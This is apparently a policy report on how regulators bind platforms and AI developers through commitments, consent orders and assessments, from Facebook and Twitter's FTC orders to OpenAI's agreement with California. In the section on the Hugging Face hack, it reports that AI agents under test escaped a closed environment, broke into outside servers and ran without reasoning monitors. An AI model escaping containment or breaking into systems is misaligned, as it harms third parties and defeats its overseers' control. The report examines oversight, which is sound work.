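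The strongest argument for commitments is that they can be more precise than the law. Chapman credits the Commission with this precision on researchers' access, because AliExpress must provide downloadable data, tailored datasets and a way to collect public data automatically, none of which the Act spells out. Meta's two-click commitment on reporting is an even clearer example. After a fine, Meta would have had to make reporting easier, but it and the Commission could have kept arguing about how easy it had to be.

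It is much easier, though, to write precise commitments about buttons and forms than about the harm itself. Meta's case also covers deceptive advertisements and disinformation, and those parts remain open after 31 months. When reporters asked why the Commission had not reached similar agreements in its other investigations, a spokesperson said platforms had not offered strong enough commitments, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The Commission was right to refuse weak promises, but users are still waiting for a remedy for scam advertisements, where they can lose the most money.

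## Facebook and Twitter: long US privacy orders checked by assessors

The FTC's orders against Twitter in 2011 and Facebook in 2012 are old enough to show how platforms behave after years under a binding order, while the EU's binding commitments are too new. The orders concern privacy and data security, not fake reviews or harmful posts, but they provide the longest record of platforms under a monitored order. Outside firms assessed both companies, and the FTC still charged both with breaking their orders.

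Twitter, now called X, came under its FTC order after hackers got into its internal systems more than once. X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), which asks the FTC to release the company from the order, sets out the terms. Twitter had to run a security programme, get an outside assessment of it every two years and stop misrepresenting how well it protected users' private information. Facebook had to run a broader privacy programme, also with regular assessments, and Google had accepted a similar order in 2011.

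In 2012 the FTC told a member of the public that Facebook's assessments would be an effective way to monitor the company. Jim Kohm, an FTC enforcement official, said the agency didn't want an auditor who would "just rubber stamp their procedures".

### How an assessment works

The company chooses and pays the assessor, usually a large accounting or consulting firm, and the FTC approves the choice. The contract between the company and the assessor is not public.

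Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explained the next steps from the published assessments of Google and Facebook. Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, found that both companies used a method that accountants call attestation:

1. The company's managers write down what they claim to do, for example that they have a process for identifying privacy risks.
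2. The managers list their controls, which are the policies and procedures that are supposed to deal with those risks, and choose the criteria for judging them.
3. The assessor looks for evidence that the controls exist and operate. It interviews staff, inspects documents and tests samples.
4. The assessor gives an opinion on whether the controls worked well enough, measured against the programme that the managers described.

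So the assessor mostly checks whether the company does what it says. If managers overlook a risk, they won't have listed a control for it, and the assessor will have nothing to test. Gray pointed out that the FTC's privacy cases usually arise from such oversights.

The public can't tell how thorough the testing was. An assessor may say it examined thousands of items without explaining what they were, and a "test" by inquiry can mean asking employees whether the managers' claims are true. Gray quoted a security expert who compared a similar certificate to letting a company "design their own high-jump bar" and then confirming that the company had cleared it.

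For example, an assessor of this kind would check that the company has a policy requiring strong passwords, whereas an auditor doing a proper technical test would try to set up an account with a weak one.

### What the published assessments left out

Google's assessments covered seven points, which Gray considered so vague or repetitive that they were meaningless. The points included having a written privacy programme, assigning employees to it and monitoring whether it was effective. As evidence, the assessor confirmed, among other things, that Google had a public privacy policy and trained some employees.

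The same assessment covered search, email, YouTube and self-driving cars. The published version from 2012 was 22 pages long, and the law professor Chris Hoofnagle asked how such a short document could account for everything Google did with personal data. The first assessment covered a period in which the FTC was pursuing Google over its treatment of Safari users, but the published text didn't mention the case. A later assessment left out Motorola for more than a year after Google bought it.

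Gray's most important finding was that neither company's published assessments appeared to trace where personal data went, inside or outside the company. She argued that without this tracing, nobody could tell whether data had gone somewhere it shouldn't have.

Gray's evidence has limits. She and Hoofnagle worked from heavily redacted documents, so some of what they missed may be in the redacted parts. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Gray had also moved to DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google. But the main criticism doesn't depend on the redacted text, because the published parts show that the managers chose the criteria. IAPP reported that the accounting firm PwC, Facebook's assessor, appeared to concede this to the New York Times.

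### Cambridge Analytica and the $5 billion penalty

While Facebook was under its 2012 order, a personality-quiz app collected data about the people who used it and their Facebook friends, and the data reached Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy. PwC still passed Facebook's privacy controls for the period.

An assessor could confirm that Facebook had rules about what app developers could do with data. Discovering the leak would have required tracing the data to the developer and asking what happened to it next. Gray found that this check was missing.

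In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook had agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it broke the 2012 order by deceiving users about their control over their personal information. Two of the five commissioners dissented, and JD Supra noted disagreement over whether the sum was large enough.

Gray had warned a year earlier that people often exaggerated the prospect of massive penalties for breaking an order. If each day counted as one violation, a single failure lasting seven years would have cost about $109 million at the maximum penalty of $42,530 per violation. Facebook paid about 46 times that. Because it settled, no court decided how to count the violations, but the company presumably feared that they would be counted by the number of users.

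The new terms were also meant to fix the assessments. The FTC could now remove the assessor as well as approve it, and the assessor had to report every quarter to a new privacy committee of Facebook's board, according to the FTC (2019). Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had to certify compliance personally every quarter, and a false certificate could bring civil and criminal penalties, according to Help Net Security's *FTC wants Facebook to boost accountability and transparency, imposes $5 billion penalty*. The Department of Justice said Facebook also had to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product.

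### The attempt to tighten Facebook's order

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking the new order too. According to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*, the agency proposed to bar Meta from using minors' data to target advertisements or feed its algorithms, and from launching new products until an assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses. The restriction on launches would have given the assessor far more power, since a bad report could have delayed a product. Meta said the accusations were "without merit".

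The case then stalled over who could change the order. Federal judge Timothy Kelly had approved the 2019 settlement in April 2020, with the FTC's order attached as an exhibit. Meta argued that only the court could revise the terms. Kelly disagreed in 2023 and said he had no power to intervene. Meta also asked a second judge to pause the FTC's proceedings on constitutional grounds. That judge refused in March 2024 and called Meta's claim of irreparable harm "exceedingly weak" (Insurance Journal (2024)).

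An appeals court reversed Kelly's ruling in May 2025 and held that the trial court had kept authority over the settlement, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit* (2025). In April 2026 the government was still defending the FTC's power to reopen the order, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026). On 12 November 2026 Meta's lawyer again told a judge that the court had exclusive jurisdiction, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

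Three and a half years after the FTC made its accusations, nobody has ruled on whether they are true. A regulator that expects to tighten an order later should therefore specify who can change it and how. But the court's involvement also has an advantage, because two commissioners would probably find it harder to cancel Facebook's order than Rytr's.

New Mexico took Meta to trial, and in September 2026 a jury found that the company had wilfully lied 26 times, including about its outside investigation of app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal (Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*). The following month a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). An appeal could still change that, but the sum is five times the FTC's penalty, and the jury decided questions that the FTC's settlement had left open.

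### Twitter's phone numbers

Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, then used some of them to target advertisements. At least three of the two-yearly assessments should have fallen due while this went on, from about May 2013 to September 2019. As far as the public record shows, no assessor raised it. Twitter itself disclosed the problem in October 2019.

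The assessors may have done their job properly, since the fault lay mainly in the scope of the 2011 order. It required them to assess Twitter's security programme, which protects data from outsiders, but in this case Twitter itself was misusing the data.

In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty and accept a new twenty-year order. The new order covers privacy as well as security, and its rules for assessors seem to address Gray and Hoofnagle's criticisms. An assessor can't base a finding primarily on the word of Twitter's managers. It must identify the evidence it examined and explain why that evidence was sufficient, and it can't withhold documents from the FTC by claiming they are confidential.

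Two weaknesses remain. The company proposes and hires the assessor, and it must send the FTC the first report but keeps later ones until the FTC asks for them.

### A sale in the middle of an order

Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter a month before the 2022 order and completed the purchase on 27 October. Within two weeks the chief privacy, information security and compliance officers had resigned, and the company had no general counsel. David Roque of the accounting firm EY, then Twitter's assessor, later testified that the whole internal audit team had gone too.

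The order gave Twitter 180 days to set up its new privacy and security programme. That period ended on 22 November, twelve days after the privacy officer resigned. The order bound Twitter's successors, so it still applied after the sale, but it couldn't stop the people who understood it from leaving. The sale didn't trigger an early assessment either, and the first one wasn't due until late July 2023, nine months after Musk took over.

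The FTC filled the gap by questioning X. X says it has answered more than 200 demand letters, but it also gives a rate of about one letter every two weeks. At that rate, 200 letters would take nearly eight years, so the 200 figure probably counts separate requests within the letters. Either way, the FTC was watching X far more closely than it appears to have watched Sunday Riley.

Some of the FTC's questions were hard to justify. In December 2022, after Musk had let journalists examine internal documents about content moderation, the FTC demanded the names of every journalist given access. The FTC had good reason to ask whether outsiders could see users' private data, which the order protects, but it could have learned that by asking what kind of access the company had granted, without a list of names.

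Roque also testified that the FTC had seemed to want to "influence the outcome of the engagement" before EY had begun work, and that the agency had told him to expect serious follow-up if his report lacked certain findings. The FTC could reasonably expect an assessor to find deficiencies after so many compliance staff had left, but an assessor who knows what findings the regulator wants isn't independent either. EY resigned in early 2023, and the FTC approved FTI Consulting to replace it.

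FTI has since completed two assessments. According to X, the second, which covered May 2023 to May 2025, found no material breach of the order. This is better evidence than Facebook's early assessments, because FTI worked under stricter rules. The first assessment should be more revealing, since it covered the year in which the compliance staff left, but the findings X quotes publicly come from the second.

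### The case for these orders

The strongest argument for the orders is that they made the penalties possible. Gray, despite her criticism, noted that companies almost never have to pay for a first privacy offence if consumers didn't lose money directly, whereas breaking an order can bring penalties without proof of harm. Facebook's $5 billion penalty and Twitter's $150 million penalty both depended on that.

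Public Citizen's *Hoofnagle on the FTC's Privacy Assessments* reproduces Hoofnagle's 2016 argument that fines on dominant platforms would have to reach nine figures to change their conduct, and that consumer agencies generally lacked the authority and political will to impose them. The FTC fined Facebook more than that in 2019. It accused the company, now called Meta, of further breaches in 2023, and whether Meta's conduct changed is still in dispute.

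The orders also seem to have made companies spend more on compliance. Meta said that by the end of 2023 it would have invested $5 billion in its privacy programme since 2019, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides With FTC In Fight With Meta Over Teens' Data*. X says it has built an entirely new programme since the sale. These are the companies' own accounts, and spending doesn't show whether privacy improved. X also says it meets many of the order's requirements through its compliance with privacy laws in Europe, India, Brazil and California, so the FTC's order is not the only reason for that work.

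Speed is the weakest part of the record. Facebook agreed to its penalty seven years after its first order, and Twitter eleven years after its own. The assessors' work does not appear to have prompted the charges in either case.

### X asks to be released

On 15 May 2026, X petitioned the FTC to cancel the 2022 order or, failing that, to end it by 31 December 2026, before the company has to start paying for the next assessment.

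X's first argument is that the company that accepted the order no longer exists. Budington (2026), in *X's FTC Petition to Waive Privacy Violation Order Should be Rejected*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, replied that a change of name should not let a company escape an order. The order's text supports him, because it names Twitter's "successors and assigns". Musk completed the purchase five months after the order, as three senators pointed out in a letter published by Senator Markey's office, so he could have taken the order into account. Accepting X's argument would let any company end an order by being sold.

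X has a better argument against the original accusation. In January 2026 a California appeals court, in a private lawsuit over the same conduct, found that Twitter's privacy policy had told users about the advertising. The state's supreme court is reviewing the case, but only on the narrow question of who can sue. The FTC wasn't a party, and Twitter gave up its right to contest the order's validity when it settled. But as in the Rytr case, the settlement meant the FTC's allegations were never tested and could be challenged later.

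X says the order has cost it nearly $17 million since 2022, or roughly $4 million a year. That seems a minor objection from a company that Musk bought for $44 billion. X also argues that the order holds back American AI, because X belongs to the same group of companies as the AI developer xAI, and it cites the cancellation of the Rytr order as a precedent.

Some critics of the order's length have concerns that go beyond X. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank, sees no good reason for orders to last twenty years by default, and Villafranco (2026) makes a similar case in *Rethinking FTC Order Duration*, written for the law firm Kelley Drye. They have a point, since it is hard to predict what a platform will look like in 2042. But Twitter began misusing phone numbers more than two years into its first order and continued until the ninth year, so a five-year order would have expired before anyone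 outside the company knew. A regulator could instead let an order end early after several clean assessments, provided they were thorough enough.

Twelve states led by Iowa support X's petition to scrap its FTC order, while privacy groups oppose it, according to MediaPost's *Musk Petition To Scrap FTC Order Draws Mixed Responses* (2026). The California Business & Consumer Services Agency (2026) warned that cancelling the order would look like another politically motivated pardon. Check My Ads (2026), a group that monitors online advertising, argued that X's current leadership is a serious risk to privacy.

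The FTC (2026) took comments until 2 July and said its commissioners would then vote. They do not appear to have voted yet. The petition went to Ferguson and Meador, the two commissioners who cancelled the Rytr order. Even if they agree with X, Meta's argument that only a court can change such terms could now be used to keep X's order in place, because a federal court in California also approved the 2022 settlement.

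## Undertakings that AI developers have already given

X wants the FTC to release it from one order, but it must also keep a permanent undertaking in Ireland about how it trains Grok, the AI chatbot made by its sister company xAI. Few AI developers have given promises of this kind. Apart from Rytr's order, which the FTC cancelled, these are the main ones:

| Promise | Date | If the company breaks it |
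|---|---|---|
| X to Ireland's data regulator, on training Grok | August 2024 | A court can punish it for contempt |
| OpenAI to California and Delaware, on safety and governance | October 2025 | California can go to court, but the terms set no penalty |
| DeepSeek to Italy's competition authority, on warnings about false output | December 2025 | The authority can impose fines |
| X and xAI to several governments, on sexualised images | January 2026 | No penalty for the broken promise itself, though the images may break national law |
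| Meta to the CMA, on the terms for its Muse agent | November 2026 | No formal undertaking, but the CMA can fine breaches of consumer law |

### X and Europeans' posts

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises how X handles personal data across the EU. On 8 August 2024 it took X to the Irish High Court because it feared that training Grok on Europeans' public posts put their rights at risk. The same day, it announced that X would stop using posts processed for this purpose between 7 May and 1 August (Data Protection Commission, *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data*, 2024). X made the promise permanent on 4 September and the court struck out the case (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The case took 27 days, far less time than any of the EU's binding commitments took.

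X's undertaking is the most binding in the table. X gave it to the court, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). If X broke it, the DPC would have to prove only that X had used the posts, not that using them was illegal.

The undertaking is also very narrow, covering only data that X processed during 87 days. The DPC evidently considered the wider question unsettled, because in April 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether X had lawfully trained Grok on Europeans' posts.

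Outsiders can't easily tell whether X has kept the promise. A tester could check whether Grok completes an unusual sentence from a post of June 2024, but the result would prove little. Grok could find the sentence by searching X, or somebody may have copied it elsewhere. Grok could also fail the test after training on the post, because a model doesn't memorise most of its training data. To find out, the DPC would have to inspect X's training records. Even if X has stopped using the posts, an existing model would keep what it has already learned from them.

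### DeepSeek's warnings in Italy

Chatbots sometimes make up facts and state them fluently, which developers call hallucination. In June 2025 Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese developer DeepSeek for not warning users enough about this. DeepSeek had shown users only a generic notice, according to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*. The AGCM closed the case in December in return for binding commitments (Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026)).

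By the end of April 2026 the AGCM had closed similar cases against Mistral, a French developer, and the Turkish company behind the chatbot NOVA AI, without finding a breach in either. Reuters reported that both companies and DeepSeek agreed to add permanent disclaimers to their chatbots, and that DeepSeek also agreed to invest in technology to reduce false output. The companies had 120 days to comply before they risked a fine, according to The Next Web's *Italy's antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI*. If DeepSeek's period ran from the decision in its case, it ended in mid-April.

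Anyone in Italy can check that the disclaimer appears by opening the chatbot. Whether it reduces harm is much less clear, because people soon stop noticing a message that never changes. The AGCM could test this by showing two groups of users the same false answers, with the disclaimer for only one group, and counting how many in each group check the facts.

DeepSeek's promise to invest addresses the harm more directly, but the published accounts give no amount and no target for the error rate. The rate may fall anyway as new models replace old ones. Mistral offers a rough comparison because it promised the disclaimer but apparently not the investment. A tester could ask both chatbots the same few hundred questions in Italian every six months and see whether DeepSeek's improves faster.

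### Grok's images of real people

Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to alter photographs of real women, and some of children, to make them appear undressed or in bikinis. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and the EU opened investigations. In January X said it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people in this way, and Indonesia and Malaysia restored access after X gave them assurances. Journalists who tested Grok in the following weeks still got sexualised images from it, even when they told it the people pictured had not consented.

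X's promise quickly failed the second and third tests. It was unusually easy to check, because a tester can use a photograph of a volunteer. X's announcement referred to Grok on X, although people could also reach the image tool through a separate app. A promise about an AI model should therefore cover every product that uses the model, or users can switch to a product the promise doesn't cover.

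### OpenAI's terms with California and Delaware

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit. In 2025 it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California, where it is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, both supervise charities and could have objected. They agreed not to, in return for OpenAI accepting a list of terms. The deal differs from a typical undertaking because neither attorney general had formally accused OpenAI of a breach. But OpenAI made promises about its future conduct for much the same reason, to avoid opposition from a regulator.

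The main terms appear in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.
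- Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the nonprofit's board.
- The company must publish a report at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

Delaware secured nearly the same terms after a review that lasted over a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

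The California agreement has no end date, and OpenAI can't leave it without the attorney general's written consent. Either side can take a dispute to the San Francisco Superior Court, but the agreement sets no penalty and appoints no assessor. The attorney general can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major transactions such as a change of control, not how OpenAI tests its models.

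#### Which terms OpenAI has kept

The most detailed check comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that regards the restructuring as a loss for the public. In September 2026 it reviewed 20 terms. It judged OpenAI compliant with five, presumed it compliant with eight, and had doubts about five. The other two were not yet due. Where the coalition presumed compliance, it knew of no breach but could not see inside the company. For example, it could only presume that OpenAI was respecting the committee's contractual right to approve safety decisions, because OpenAI has not published the contract.

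One of the two terms not yet due required an extra director. On 9 September, nearly seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who also joined the safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, an assessment by critics of the company, calls the appointment the bare minimum, because nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sit on both boards. That is a fair criticism of the agreement, but OpenAI did what it had promised. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

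The other was the annual report, which OpenAI does not appear to have published by early December, more than a month after the anniversary of the deal. The agreement gives no exact date, so OpenAI may argue that it still has time. But this is the only term that requires it to report publicly on its progress.

The committee has used its power over releases. In May 2026, its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by requesting more data. This is better evidence than most platforms' undertakings have produced, because a company loses something when it delays a release. However, the public doesn't know when the delays happened or why. The committee had held its authority since September 2024, so the agreement preserved an existing safeguard.

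#### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. According to Not For Private Gain, which draws on OpenAI's technical report, there were earlier warnings. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed the tests. The monitors that normally read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

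The committee's most prominent power, to halt a release, was no use here because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee could have required safeguards during testing, but only if it knew of the danger. OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone told the committee. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to this oversight, and the committee's members are part-time directors.

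It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke the agreement. The term most relevant to the hack requires directors to ignore shareholders' interests when they decide on safety. To prove a breach, the attorney general would have to show that the directors made a decision and what they were thinking when they made it, but employees seem to have made the choices in June and July. A promise by OpenAI to run its monitors on every test would have been far easier to enforce.

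California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breaking the agreement (California Department of Justice, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*). Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits from the practices at issue. The agreement left him free to bring such a case, and it is in the same court that would hear a dispute over the agreement.

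The lawsuit also casts doubt on OpenAI's promise to give the attorney general's office "timely information about its operations". Bonta had to serve a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He now alleges that OpenAI replied with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, although it admitted losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing.

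OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, had published detailed technical and independent reports, and was being singled out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations. If Bonta is right, he did not get the information he needed from the quarterly meetings even after a serious incident, and a future agreement should specify which incidents the company must report and how soon.

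### Meta's terms for Muse

Muse is Meta's personal AI agent, which can carry out tasks for a user with varying degrees of independence. Meta launched it in Britain on 24 November 2026, after several weeks of talks with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) reported that Meta had changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers.

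The timing is the best feature of this case. Google and Amazon signed their undertakings years after the CMA began to investigate, whereas Muse's British users had the better terms from the first day. But Meta apparently gave no formal undertaking, so it could change the terms again. The CMA also did not say which terms Meta had changed. To find out, an outsider would have to compare the British terms with those in countries where Muse launched earlier.

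Fair terms are also weak evidence of how an agent behaves. A tester could ask Muse to buy something within a spending limit and record whether it asks for approval first and whether it goes over the limit. The CMA has set up a form for users to report problems, and says it will closely review how Muse works in practice and "will not hesitate to act". It gave Facebook almost the same warning in 2021 and then took no action. It can now impose fines itself, so this warning is more credible.

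### Voluntary pledges

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and eight more companies joined that September. The companies promised to test their products before release, protect their systems and earn public trust. The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and no agency could penalise a company for breaking them.

The commitments were also narrow in scope, at first covering only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They therefore did not apply to a new model that only matched the best model from a rival company.

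That study scored the companies against a detailed checklist, based on what each had disclosed publicly. The average score was just over half the available marks. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run a trained model.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. One company may guard its model weights well but say little about how, since details could help thieves, while another may describe a safeguard it rarely uses. The low average is still a poor result, because publishing the information would have been the easiest part of keeping the promises. A high score shows at most that a company has passed the first of the four tests.

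In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Each framework would set thresholds above which the company considered risks intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below them. This was more precise than the White House pledge because it set a deadline and required a document that anyone could look for. Even so, xAI had published only a draft by the deadline. The companies also chose their own thresholds, much as Facebook's managers chose the criteria for their own privacy assessments.

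OpenAI shows what can happen when such a framework acquires legal force. California can now penalise a developer that doesn't follow the framework it files under the state's AI safety law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new document for that law and for the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain compared it with OpenAI's older voluntary framework and found it weaker:

| Subject | Older voluntary framework | Framework with legal force |
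|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | OpenAI works with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models used only inside the company | Covered | Mostly not covered |
| A model that reaches a critical capability | OpenAI stops further development | No such promise |

OpenAI had a reason to be cautious in a document that could lead to fines, and its older framework remains in effect. But OpenAI last updated that framework in April 2025, after promising to review it at least once a year. In August 2026, OpenAI said it would revise the framework after the Hugging Face hack. By then, its next model, Astra, was already approaching the critical level for hacking ability.

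OpenAI may have failed to meet even the weaker document. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had released its latest models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on losing control of a model (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If the group is right, OpenAI may have broken California's law as well as its own commitment, and outsiders noticed because it had promised to publish the assessments.

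On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four outside groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models' behaviour, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. These assessors could find problems that Facebook's assessors could not, because they examine the models themselves and not just a list of controls that managers wrote. But the scheme is an OpenAI pilot, and the company could presumably end it without asking a regulator.

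Voluntary limits may also end when a company changes owner. The chatbot company Character.AI restricted what minors could do on its service after a lawsuit blamed its chatbots for a child's suicide, and then went bankrupt. In October 2026, 40 attorneys general warned the bankruptcy court that the limits were not compulsory and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Twitter's FTC order, by contrast, still applied after Musk bought the company.

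By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's plan to auction its platform on 1 December, along with the private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026)). The states had been investigating Character.AI since the 2024 lawsuit, but they don't appear to have secured a signed settlement before it went bankrupt. No US state appears to have announced a safety settlement with a frontier AI developer in the second half of 2026.

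## Where frontier AI developers resemble platforms and where they do not

Apart from Rytr's cancelled order, AI developers have made no promises through the procedures that regulators in Brussels and Washington are now most likely to use. Those procedures differ in what they cover and in what a company would pay for breaking a promise.

### Two routes in Brussels

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under *Article 93* of the Act, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the model has "systemic risk", the Act's label for the most capable models, the developer can offer measures to reduce that risk, and the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no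 further grounds for action.

The procedure resembles the one that TikTok, AliExpress and Meta used under the Digital Services Act, but the penalty for breaking a commitment is much less certain. The Digital Services Act, as published by Prighter, makes a broken commitment a separate ground for a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* gives four grounds for fining a model developer:

- breaking the AI Act's rules
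- withholding information or supplying false information
- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- refusing access to a model

The Commission could argue that a binding commitment counts as a requested measure. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), give this some support because they mention "measures requested" in the paragraph on commitments, but the same sentence lists broken commitments separately. The rules clearly let the Commission reopen a case when a company breaks its commitments. However, it might then have to prove the original breach, which a settlement is supposed to avoid. The Commission may therefore do better to request a measure formally than to accept the same measure as a commitment.

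The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must take a company's commitments into account when it sets the fine, so a developer that has made commitments might pay less.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have made any developer's commitments binding under Article 93 yet.

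On 31 August the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, and OpenAI must meet the extra duties by January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI could then also offer binding commitments in any case the Commission opened under the Act, and would risk a fine of up to 6% of turnover if it broke them.

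It is unsettled how much of ChatGPT the DSA designation covers. The designation is based on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, but most people know the product as a chatbot that doesn't necessarily search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*) think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. The designation would easily cover a commitment about how ChatGPT chooses and cites websites. Whether it covered one about how ChatGPT talks to a distressed teenager would depend on that argument, and it probably wouldn't cover one about tests inside OpenAI's laboratories.

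### The FTC and Congress

The FTC announced its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic on 30 September 2026, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). By mid-October the agency had subpoenaed both companies, sending each 50 pages of demands about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On 26 October it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

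If the FTC finds grounds for a case, the investigation may well end in a consent order. The agency's power covers unfair and deceptive practices, so it could most easily justify an order that forbids a company from misrepresenting its safety practices, much as Facebook's order dealt with claims about privacy. Anthropic has warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, which would go much further than such an order.

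The penalty for breaking such an order would again depend on how a court counted violations. If it counted each day as a violation, a year would cost at most $19.4 million, but if it counted each misled user, 100,000 users could cost $5.3 billion. A developer would also know that the FTC cancelled Rytr's order partly because it burdened AI innovation.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.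 Its July version had a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day (Trahan's office, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026), but its sponsor has since revised the bill.

Summaries of the bills mention no procedure for accepting undertakings, but a regulator that can block a release would probably negotiate the conditions for allowing it.

The table applies each maximum to a hypothetical company that has a turnover of 40 billion, in euros or dollars, and breaks one term for a year.

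| Route | Status in December 2026 | Maximum for a breach | Cost in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act commitment | In force | 3% of turnover, if the Commission can establish a listed ground | €1.2 billion |
| Digital Services Act commitment | Available for ChatGPT once its extra duties apply | 6% of turnover, plus daily payments | €2.4 billion, plus daily payments |
| FTC consent order | Investigation under way | $53,088 per violation | $19.4 million, if a court counts by the day |
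| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill | $1 million per violation per day | $365 million |

Under MONITOR or SAFE, a blocked release could cost a developer more than any of these fines.

### What outsiders can see

A released chatbot is at least as easy to test as a review page. It is easier to test repeatedly than Facebook's review groups were, because a tester can send it the same thousand questions every month and compare the answers. Once OpenAI's new duties apply, researchers will also have a right under the Digital Services Act to the publicly accessible data on ChatGPT's interface.

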